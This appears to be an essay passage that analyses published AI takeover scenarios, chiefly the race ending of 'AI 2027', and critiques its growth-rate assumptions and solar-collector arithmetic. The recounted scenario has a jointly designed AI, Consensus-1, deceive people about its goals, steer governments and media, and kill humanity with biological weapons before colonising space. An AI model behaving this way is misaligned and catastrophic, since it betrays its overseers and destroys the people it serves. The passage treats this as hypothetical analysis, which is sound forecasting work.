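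*One Extinction Scenario*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses that the story in Part II of the book isn't a prediction. *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the same site, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares set the story in the near future because a later date would have required more invented details. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the path, and the story follows one of many routes open to its AI, Sable. The story is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would expand on Earth before going to space.

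*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed order of events. In one of its two endings, the race between AI companies continues, and superintelligent AIs in the United States and China begin to direct industry in 2028. Both countries set up special economic zones, where the AIs tell human workers how to build factories. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the economy makes it grow faster.

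The American and Chinese AIs avoid a war by designing a joint successor, Consensus-1. People believe it will serve both countries, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. In late 2029 it opens new zones around the world and speeds up the manufacturing needed for space exploration.

By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI has governments and the media under its influence, so it easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. For about three months it builds around them, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills them with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies, perhaps to revive them later.

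The robots spread throughout the solar system only after this. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material to form rings of satellites around the Sun. If the collectors were as heavy as those in the Mercury plan, three trillion tonnes would catch only about one fifty-millionth of the Sun's light, so the satellites would hardly reduce the sunlight reaching Earth. AI 2027's summary ends with self-copying probes leaving to colonise space.

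Kokotajlo and colleagues base the speed of growth in their story on several comparisons. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, some plants and insects double in weeks, and floating algae might one day double twice a day. They say the story speeds up economic growth by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold. If today's economy doubles every 20 years, it would then double about every eight months, or only two or three times from mid-2028 to early 2030. That seems far too few doublings to fill large parts of the ocean.

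The scenario doesn't calculate how much Consensus-1 would lose by leaving people some of the Earth. By Ord's figure, another month of building around them would have lost it about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies. The AI delays its betrayal for an unusually long time to make success more certain. It doesn't wait for people's sake, since Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the American AI, whose goals it partly inherits, cares as little about human preferences as most people care about insects' preferences.
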